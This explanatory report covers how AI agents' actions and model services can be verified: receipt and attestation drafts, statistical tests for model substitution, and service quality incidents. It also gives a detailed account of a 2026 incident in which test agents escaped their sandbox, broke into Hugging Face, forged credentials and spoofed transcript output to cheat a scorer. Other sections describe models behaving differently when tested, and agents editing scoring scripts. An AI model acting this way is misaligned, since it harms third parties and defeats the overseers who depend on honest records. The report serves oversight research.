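Two Internet-Drafts are unusually explicit about what receipts do not prove. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. Drafts expire after at most six months, and individual drafts like these carry no IETF endorsement.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that the software that acts also writes the record, so every field comes from the system that readers are unsure they can trust. The signature shows which key signed the record but not what software was using the key. Sokolov proposes linking each record to a fresh hardware attestation, which TRACE does in its own way. Readers then know which recording software was running and can look for flaws in it. But the record is still a self-report. If the payment tool returns "paid" and the bank later rejects the transfer, a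 recorder that works correctly on perfect hardware will still have signed "paid". *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that the hardware "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because readers must now trust the chip maker and the verifier.

Sokolov tested only the hardware half of the idea, using an emulated security chip and an open-source verifier called Veraison. Veraison rejected evidence in which Sokolov had changed one byte, and it flagged an incorrect software digest. Sokolov did not test whether it would detect the reuse of an old attestation.

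The other draft, Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), describes a receipt that records the action, the decision on it and the kind of party behind it, such as a person or a service. The receipt proves that the record was signed with a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. Toraman says it doesn't prove that the agent acted wisely, that its information was true, that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, or that anything happened in the physical world. Toraman's software is also unfinished. It omits two fields that SCITT requires, so a log that follows the standard could reject its receipts.

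*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) goes further and splits the receipt into four records. For a payment by Assistant A, the first would state that the rules allowed it, the second that somebody sent or received the instruction, the third that the payment program tried to carry it out, and the fourth that somebody saw the money arrive. None of these implies the next. If the third record is missing, the checking software reports it as missing and does not infer whether the payment went through. Four records take more work than a single receipt, but they prevent an operator from presenting evidence that it told an agent to stop as evidence that the agent stopped.

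AIREP has had some outside testing. One independent programmer wrote software that produces its records, and another wrote software that checks them. The checker's results matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak's project attributes the one mismatch to a mistake in the expected answer. The two programs were written for different versions of the format, so nobody has yet shown that one outsider's software can check another's records.

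### Actions that leave no receipt

If an action isn't recorded, there is no signature to check, and the omission may be innocent. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested a recorder for AI agents in ten scenarios. It caught every expected call to a model or an MCP tool, but covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios required, because it can't yet capture some types of event. Those events would be missing from an otherwise valid record.

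Omissions can also be deliberate. An operator could run a second copy of Assistant A without the gateway, or an agent with a Salesforce password could log in directly. Keeping the passwords inside the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections would make direct logins harder. AgenTrust offers an experimental sandbox for blocking those connections. Neither measure would stop the operator from running a second copy.

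Numbering the receipts is the simplest way to expose a deletion. In Toraman's format, each receipt has the next number in a series and contains the hash of the previous receipt. If Assistant A makes five calls and someone deletes the third receipt, a reader sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the hash in receipt 4 matches none of the remaining receipts. If someone instead deletes the fifth, receipts 1 to 4 still pass every check, and a reader can detect the deletion only from a separate signed checkpoint that gives the latest number. An operator that holds the signing key could also hide a deletion by renumbering and re-signing the whole series, unless an outside log already had the originals.

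The sample TRACE record counts the calls within one session but has no sequence number of its own. An operator could therefore withhold an entire session without leaving a gap. A counter that the TEE increased with every record would help, as long as restarting the machine didn't reset it.

Numbers don't help if the recorder never saw the action, or if the machine stopped between the action and the record. Recording the intention first deals with the second case. The gateway saves "about to pay supplier X", waits for confirmation that the record is on the disk, and only then forwards the payment. If the machine stops before recording the result, the log contains an intention without a result, and an auditor knows to ask the bank. Beshane's slower modes also save the decision before giving the caller permission to act.

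Signed acknowledgements can expose a log that drops a record, but a tool could enforce recording more strictly by rejecting every request that arrives without proof of a logged intention. If Salesforce did this, an agent that bypassed the gateway could not use it. Browsers enforce the logging of certificates in the same way. So far none of these projects has persuaded the owners of popular tools to do it, and customers would find tools that accept unrecorded requests more convenient.

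### A second record from the other side

The best evidence of an omitted action comes from the system that the agent acted on. A bank, for example, keeps its own list of payments, which Assistant A's operator can't edit. In an example from Sokolov's draft, a person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. An auditor would check the agent's record against the authorisation and the bank's entry. If the bank lists 1,000 payments from the agent's account and the operator can produce only 997 receipts, three payments need explaining. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), who work at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, likewise want the parties to an agent's work to keep linked records.

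To check that their records concern the same action, the two sides can hash the request in an agreed form and compare the results. This also keeps the details out of a public log. However, someone who knew the other details of a payment could work out the amount from a plain hash, because there are only a million possible amounts between €0.01 and €10,000, and hashing them all takes seconds. Toraman's format therefore also allows a keyed hash, which outsiders can't compute without a secret that the two sides share with the auditor.

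TRACE doesn't include the tool's side yet. Siddique describes attesting the tool server as a later phase, and even then the record would cover only tools that adopt the scheme. Ordinary bank statements would be useful much sooner, because banks already produce them independently of the AI company.

Many actions involve no independent party. When an agent edits files on its operator's computers or queries its operator's database, the operator controls both the agent and the system it acts on. Abak's format requires each observer to state whether it is independent. The checking software accepts this claim only if the observer has a different verified identity and a different key, and the reader's own policy accepts it as independent. For purely internal actions, no observer would qualify, so the reader would have to rely on the operator's recorder and the hardware it runs on. The same is true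 of an assistant's answers to its users, unless the users keep their own copies.

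## Testing model services from outside

Attestation requires the operator's cooperation, but anyone with access to an AI service can send it prompts and study the replies. A customer or researcher may want to know whether the service is running the advertised model and whether that model has changed. A company that sells access to a large model can save money by quietly serving a smaller or more heavily compressed one.

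### Comparing two sets of replies

A single reply proves little because a model chooses its words partly at random. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with every copy set to pick the most likely word each time. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to compare many replies statistically.

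Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method that most later work builds on:

1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the text.
2. Run a reference copy of the model and collect about ten replies to each prompt. Then collect as many from the service, with the same settings. This takes 250 requests.
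3. Score how alike two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate *D* = *s*(R,R) + *s*(S,S) − 2*s*(R,S). Here *s*(R,R) is the average similarity between two reference replies, *s*(S,S) between two service replies, and *s*(R,S) between one of each. If the same model wrote them all, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero.
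5. Find out how large *D* can get by chance. One way is to shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate *D*, and repeat this many times.
6. Raise an alarm if the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The false-alarm rate is then 5%, so about one honest service in 20 would fail a single check, and a tester who checks every day has to allow for that.

To find out whether a service has changed, the tester uses yesterday's replies from the same service as the reference.

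In simulations with 250 replies, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put hidden watermarks in their text. It nearly always detected replies from a completely different model, but the rate fell to about 75% between two of Meta's Llama models. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit weights from the same weights at 16 bits, a difference few users would care about.

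Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every check, and one was about as far from the real Llama as GPT-3.5 was. That service's replies were also less varied than those from Meta's version, so either a changed setting or a different model could explain the result. All of Together.ai's services passed. Liang co-founded that company and disclosed this in the paper.

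### Compressed models and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting a dishonest seller, and most worked badly. They trained programs to recognise a model's writing style, using 10,000 samples from each version. Earlier researchers had told different models apart this way with about 98% accuracy, but the programs did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy. Asking the model what it was didn't work either. Models usually gave the right family name but not the right size or degree of compression, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false name. Benchmarks were little help because compression barely changed the scores. On a standard knowledge test, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when compressed.

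They also got weaker results from Gao and colleagues' test than its inventors had. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time. It did better for larger models, but when the simulated seller used the compressed copy for only 20% of replies and the original for the rest, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. A seller could therefore keep a fifth of the savings and be flagged about as often as an honest seller.

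*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations, gets one reply to each from the service, and generates 100 replies to each from a reference copy of the model. The reference model scores how surprising each reply is, based on each token's position in its list of likely next tokens. If the service's reply to a prompt is more surprising than 73 of the 100 reference replies, its rank is 0.73. The 100 ranks, one per prompt, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the same model, so bunched ranks indicate that the service differs from the reference copy.

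The table compares the detection rates of this test and Gao and colleagues' method, each using 100 requests. Each rate is an average over cases where the altered model produced from 0% to 100% of the replies.

| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama compressed to 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral compressed to 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma compressed to 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
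| The same three models compressed to 8 bits | 4.9–13.2% | 4.3–15.8% |
| Hidden instruction to ignore safety rules | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit compression, but both are good at detecting a hidden instruction that switches off a model's safety training, which matters far more to most users.

A failed test doesn't show what is wrong. Zhu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' method to check a Mistral model on the Hugging Face service, and it raised an alarm every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

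### Hourly checks with token probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some services return the highest of these probabilities with the reply. The probabilities contain far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use them in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the top probabilities. Because the numbers vary slightly between requests, they average ten requests, compare the averages with earlier ones, and use shuffling to check whether the difference is more than chance.

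Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, their test scored 91.5%, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin's test could detect a single step of additional training. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, running it every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, and running the older test would cost $146.

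At that price they could watch 189 services hourly for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes. This fits Ristea and Mavroudis's suspicion that many of OpenAI's new configuration identifiers have little effect on the answers, although the two studies may not cover the same months.

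The main weakness is that operators can withhold the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. Anthropic did not offer them when Cai and colleagues compared companies in March 2025. An operator can also make the test harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1, although its own interface still accepted them. A dishonest operator could store the old probabilities for the letter "x" and keep returning them after changing the model. The test can also miss changes that appear only later in a reply, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

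### Moonshot's checks on other sellers

The developer of a model with public weights has its own reason to check the companies that serve it, because customers may blame the model for those companies' mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, received complaints about odd benchmark scores after releasing Kimi K2 Thinking. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these complaints to wrong settings, but reports that further tests found widespread differences between Moonshot AI's own service and other companies'.

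Moonshot AI's first checking program tests tool calls. It replays a fixed set of conversations and compares a service's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for one version. That version uses 2,000 conversations, half of the full set. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025, with a required similarity score of at least 73%. Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks' service made 1,703, or 13% fewer. All of the Fireworks calls were in the correct format, so a check of format alone would have missed the difference.

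Moonshot released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6, including a five-minute test of reading text in images and a long mathematics test meant to expose compression that short tests miss. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also lets sellers test their systems before a model's release and plans a public ranking. It gives no detection rate for dishonest sellers, and most of the questions are public, so a seller could recognise them and answer with the real model. The checks are therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation for the model, fixed an engineer's copy of Kimi K2 that had done badly on the tool-call check. Moonshot competes with the companies it plans to rank, which is another reason to want an independent tester.

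### Closed models have no public reference copy

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download GPT-6 or Claude and run a reference copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's official service as the reference for testing resellers. The test consists of five simple requests, such as picking a letter, number or colour at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models.

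Suppose the official service, asked 1,000 times, picks blue 600 times, green 250 times and red 150 times. A reseller's version, asked 50 times, picks blue 20 times, green 17 times and red 13 times. If both used the same model, the expected counts for the reseller would be about 30, 13 and 8. The standard chi-squared test takes the squared gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for both services. Here the total is 8.45, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about 1.5% of the time. Miao and colleagues combine the results of all five questions in a way that gives heavy weight to a single very unusual result.

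The test covered 16 models from ten families, with each model posing as each of the others. An audit took 250 requests. For the four models examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the reference answers took another 5,000 requests and cost less than a dollar. However, a reseller that served the right model with an extra hidden instruction could still fail the test.

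In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and examined 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more were suspiciously different from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers don't call this proof of fraud, because a match with another model's behaviour is only probabilistic evidence. They also warn that a service could change its model after passing a test.

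Comparing a reseller with the official service can't show whether the official service is running the model its operator claims. If Assistant A's operator replaced version 7 everywhere, the resellers' answers would change along with the official ones. Outsiders could still notice the change by comparing new answers with stored ones. But if the operator had never served the version described in its system card, outsiders would have no answers from that version to compare with.

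### What users noticed before Anthropic did

Operators also test their own services, and two episodes at Anthropic show how those tests compared with users' complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

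Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and began investigating only late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), the entry on Anthropic's public status page, records the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

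An outside test might have missed the early stage as well. When 0.8% of requests were misdirected, a set of 250 prompts would have contained about two of them, far too few for the tests described above. The fault was also "sticky" (a user who reached the wrong server tended to go back to it), so a tester with one account might have seen nothing wrong, or almost nothing but bad answers. A tester who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud would have had little chance of finding the fault, because it never affected more than 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and affected almost none on Google's.

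Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to the programming tool. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and told users so. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one test by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Again, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool had reproduced the problems users reported at first. InfoQ (2026) notes that many employees were not using the same version of the tool as the public.

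This time a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and published an audit that found a shift in Claude's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic's direct interface for developers worked normally throughout, so someone who tested Claude only there would have found no fault while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

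In both episodes, users noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them, although the only full account of the causes is Anthropic's own. But complaints alone are weak evidence that a service has changed, since users also complained about Claude 3 in 2024, when Anthropic said it had changed nothing. Saved records like Laurenzo's are much better evidence because they let someone compare the same kind of work before and after a suspected change.

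### Operators can recognise a test

Many of these tests are easy to spot because few ordinary customers ask for a random colour 50 times or send the letter "x" every hour. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest seller could keep a list of known test questions, send matching requests to the real model, and send all others to a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues note that their estimate of how often a reseller substitutes another model applies only to the test requests, and that ordinary customers might get the substitute far more often.

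To make tests look like ordinary use, Zhu and colleagues take prompts from real conversations and send each one once. The more ordinary the tests look, the more real traffic a cheating seller has to serve honestly, and the less it saves. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a seller that knows the method. Such a seller could work out which prompts are likely to produce unusual ranks and send those to the real model.

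Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use, which makes it harder to favour a known tester. This would also have helped with Anthropic's sticky fault, since different accounts would have reached different servers. The accounts need to look independent, because if a laboratory opens twenty on the same day and pays for them with the same card, they are hardly better than one.

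The measurer can announce each test in a public log without revealing its timing beforehand. It can log a hash of the prompts, the time and the name of the service, then reveal all three after the test.

### Models can recognise a test too

Even if the operator is honest, the model itself may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with malicious software, which often checks whether it is running on a security researcher's machine and behaves harmlessly if it is. The paper cites studies in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a test or a real request, an ability that grew with model size. In another experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave only when the prompt gave a certain year, and the behaviour survived ordinary safety training.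 These are controlled demonstrations, as the paper stresses, and don't show that models in service behave this way.

This problem affects safety tests much more than identity tests. A model can falsely pass a safety test just by being more careful than usual, but to falsely pass an identity test it would have to imitate another model's choice of colours or words. A safety result can therefore be misleading even when nobody has swapped the model and all the evidence about its identity is correct.

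Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same task in several settings and reporting the worst result, since a model that recognises one setting as a test may not recognise another. For agents, they suggest realistic trial runs with tools like the real ones and a safeguard that blocks irreversible actions, such as payments. Testers can treat an agent's repeated checks for signs of a test as a warning sign. They should also repeat tests after release, at unpredictable times. None of this guarantees an accurate result. Makers of malicious software have kept finding new ways to detect analysis for decades, and Aonzo and colleagues expect a similar contest over AI.

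### Identity tests and safety

A safety test from outside has one advantage over an attestation or a test on a copy of the weights, because it covers the whole service as users get it, including filters and hidden instructions. In 2025, the Grok chatbot on X had three incidents involving changes to its hidden instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed employees for two and a faulty update for the third. None of these changes would have altered a digest of the model's weights.

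Measuring safety this way takes many more requests than checking identity. A tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Assistant A's harmful-answer rate from 2.4% to 6.1%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would need about 470 prompts before the change and 470 after it. Detecting a rise from 2.4% to 3.0% would take about 11,500 each time. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, whereas a program can count colours.

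Identity tests can't replace this work, because the amount a model's wording changes is a poor guide to the effect on safety. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far a service's replies were from the reference and how much its accuracy on programming tasks differed. New training on a narrow subject may remove an important safeguard while altering far fewer words than a harmless change of setting. Using the wrong model can also distort safety research. When Zhang and colleagues measured harmful behaviour through shadow services, some scores were lower than the official model's and others were nearly twice as high.

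The two kinds of test work best together. Chauvin and colleagues see their hourly check as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller investigation. A daily identity test could also stand in for repeated attestations between safety tests. It would be weaker evidence, since a small or partial change could go unnoticed, but it wouldn't require the operator's consent.

Outside testing can't reliably detect rare failures. If a tester sent 1,000 prompts and got no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would give about 3,000 harmful answers daily.

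## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw to exploit, but many of the agents looked for ways to cheat instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

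OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how GPT-5.6 behaves in service. It is good evidence about measurement, because the environment that failed was built to measure AI systems and the agents in it were trying to get a false score. Several organisations also kept records of the same events, so investigators could compare what was visible from inside and from outside.

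### Who knew what, and when

Sources give different dates for the incident. The Decoder puts the start at 9 July, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face at 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives 8 July for the start and 17 July for the first contact. The start dates differ partly because sources count different events as the start. The test runs began on 7 July, agents reached the internet early on 8 July, and the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct dates from 9 July. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July.

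The table follows the companies' own documents, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds signs that agents had taken control of a shared software store | OpenAI's incident responders |
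| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after testing resumed | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face, then run commands there | Apparently nobody |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure | The public, but not which model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about its own systems | OpenAI, which saw no link to Hugging Face |
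| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | The public |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion less than two and a half days after internal data first leaked. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until nine days after that first leak. On 17 July, before it knew this, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

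The alert on 19 July concerned different activity, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies recognised that this was one incident only when they shared their findings. They might have taken much longer to do so if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems.

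In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but the statement leaves out how the company learned what it meant. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two companies' disclosures, published five days apart, as accounts of the same intrusion from opposite sides.

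### The records at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion through its own security records, which a language model uses to separate real warnings from routine noise. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the first signals may not have reached anyone until Monday.

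Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions, the last of them at 14:14 on 13 July, by matching some of the agents' logs with the logs of Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face had retrieved the agents' logs while stopping the attack, from another company's server that the agents had used as a base.

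The agents could have tampered with either set, because they controlled the borrowed server and had administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's machines. DigiNotar's investigators had the same problem in 2011. Hugging Face's reconstruction is more convincing than theirs because the two sets agreed, and an intruder who wanted to hide an action would have had to alter both consistently. Transcripts from inside OpenAI later showed the same end date for the intrusion.

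Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers instead. A measurer that relies on an AI company's model to grade answers or read logs could face the same problem, which would be especially awkward if that company were under investigation.

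### The records at OpenAI

OpenAI had far more evidence than Hugging Face and had it earlier. Its systems kept transcripts of what each agent did, including its written reasoning. The agents had also left notes for one another in the shared software store, which OpenAI's staff called a message board. Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

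Hardly anybody was watching these records at the time. OpenAI had automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, but focused it on its own use of coding agents rather than on research tests. It now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested that claim, and a faster alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists earlier signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, including the alert on 27 June. The staff on duty traced that alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

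OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence afterwards. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

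The researchers write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The researchers checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers then took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor with an independent list of an AI system's actions could check live status claims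 the same way, by picking some actions at random and asking the operator for the matching records.

The transcripts had weaknesses as evidence. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse most of it. They didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule it out, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An investigator would do better to use a model from a different company, as Hugging Face did.

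### Altered transcripts

The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents put a lot of work into altering the record, and some succeeded. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false output from the agents' tools. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

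Wijk and colleagues found only alterations that were small, obvious trials. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed deceiving the scorer, not people. But more skilful alterations would have been harder to find, and the researchers say they may have missed some.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside researchers' finding, since they describe the transcripts they worked from as the real record. OpenAI may have been referring to a different log. The researchers' account is better supported because it includes a count and an example, but outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without seeing the files.

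An append-only log would have solved only part of this problem. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed old messages by then, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each day's records to an outside log, anyone could have checked a week later whether the records of 13 July had changed. But a transcript that already contained "SPOOFTEST" would still have had a valid hash. To catch output that is already false when it is logged, someone has to keep a second record of the tools' output on a machine the agents can't control and compare the two.

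### Signing keys within a model's reach

On 19 July, in a separate test run, another of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material and used it to create an administrator credential for itself, as Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's report, earlier agents had taken the key from the shared software store on 13 July and left it where others could read it. The store accepted the new credential because its signature was valid.

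OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but this gave little protection while the key remained in use, because anyone with the key could have issued a new credential immediately. Only replacing the key could prevent this, and OpenAI had no reason to replace it until it knew about the theft. At Hugging Face, agents similarly used the company's own signing material to forge an access token and download a private file.

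These keys controlled access to computers and had nothing to do with safety results, but software that checks signatures would treat a key for signing safety results the same way. If a laboratory kept its signing key on the computer that tested Assistant A, an agent that found the key could sign a false result in the laboratory's name. An agent could also forge signed receipts from its own gateway if it could get the gateway's key.

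The signing key has to be on a machine that the tested system can't reach and has no password for. A hardware security module wouldn't be enough, because an agent that controlled a connected computer could still use the module to sign. Nor is it enough to keep the key in a different building or at a different company, since Hugging Face was a different company.

The same applies to the credentials of monitoring tools. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. Staff started shutting down the test runs about three hours later. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool, but if they had found those credentials before the alert and used them to disable the tool, the alert might never have come.

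### Experiments on interfering with evaluators

The incident involved unusually capable agents and some impossible tasks. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Experiments with ordinary tasks show that agents may also interfere with tests under less extreme conditions.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) gave AI agents three routine machine-learning jobs: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including the script that calculated the score, and their instructions were only to improve the score. The experiments used two models with public weights, TinyLlama and Qwen.

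In half of the runs, the agent tried to change the scoring script. Where nothing prevented this, every such run counted as a compromise. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script from outside the workspace, no attempt succeeded. Scoring this way made a typical run 25% to 31% slower.

Any edit to the script counted as trying to change it, even a clumsy one with no apparent purpose. The rate was one half for both models, but Atinafu and Cohen ran two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design may have edited the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever. If so, we could infer little about agents in general from the rate. The effect of the lock is more reliable because it doesn't depend on why the agent edited the file.

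Locking the scoring script didn't stop other kinds of cheating. In a second set of runs, the researchers used prepared attacks, some of which read the test answers during training. These always succeeded when only the script was locked, and failed only when the researchers also blocked access to the answers. The study also assumed that agents would stay in their workspace. OpenAI's agents didn't, so a clean copy of the script on the same network might not have been safe from them.

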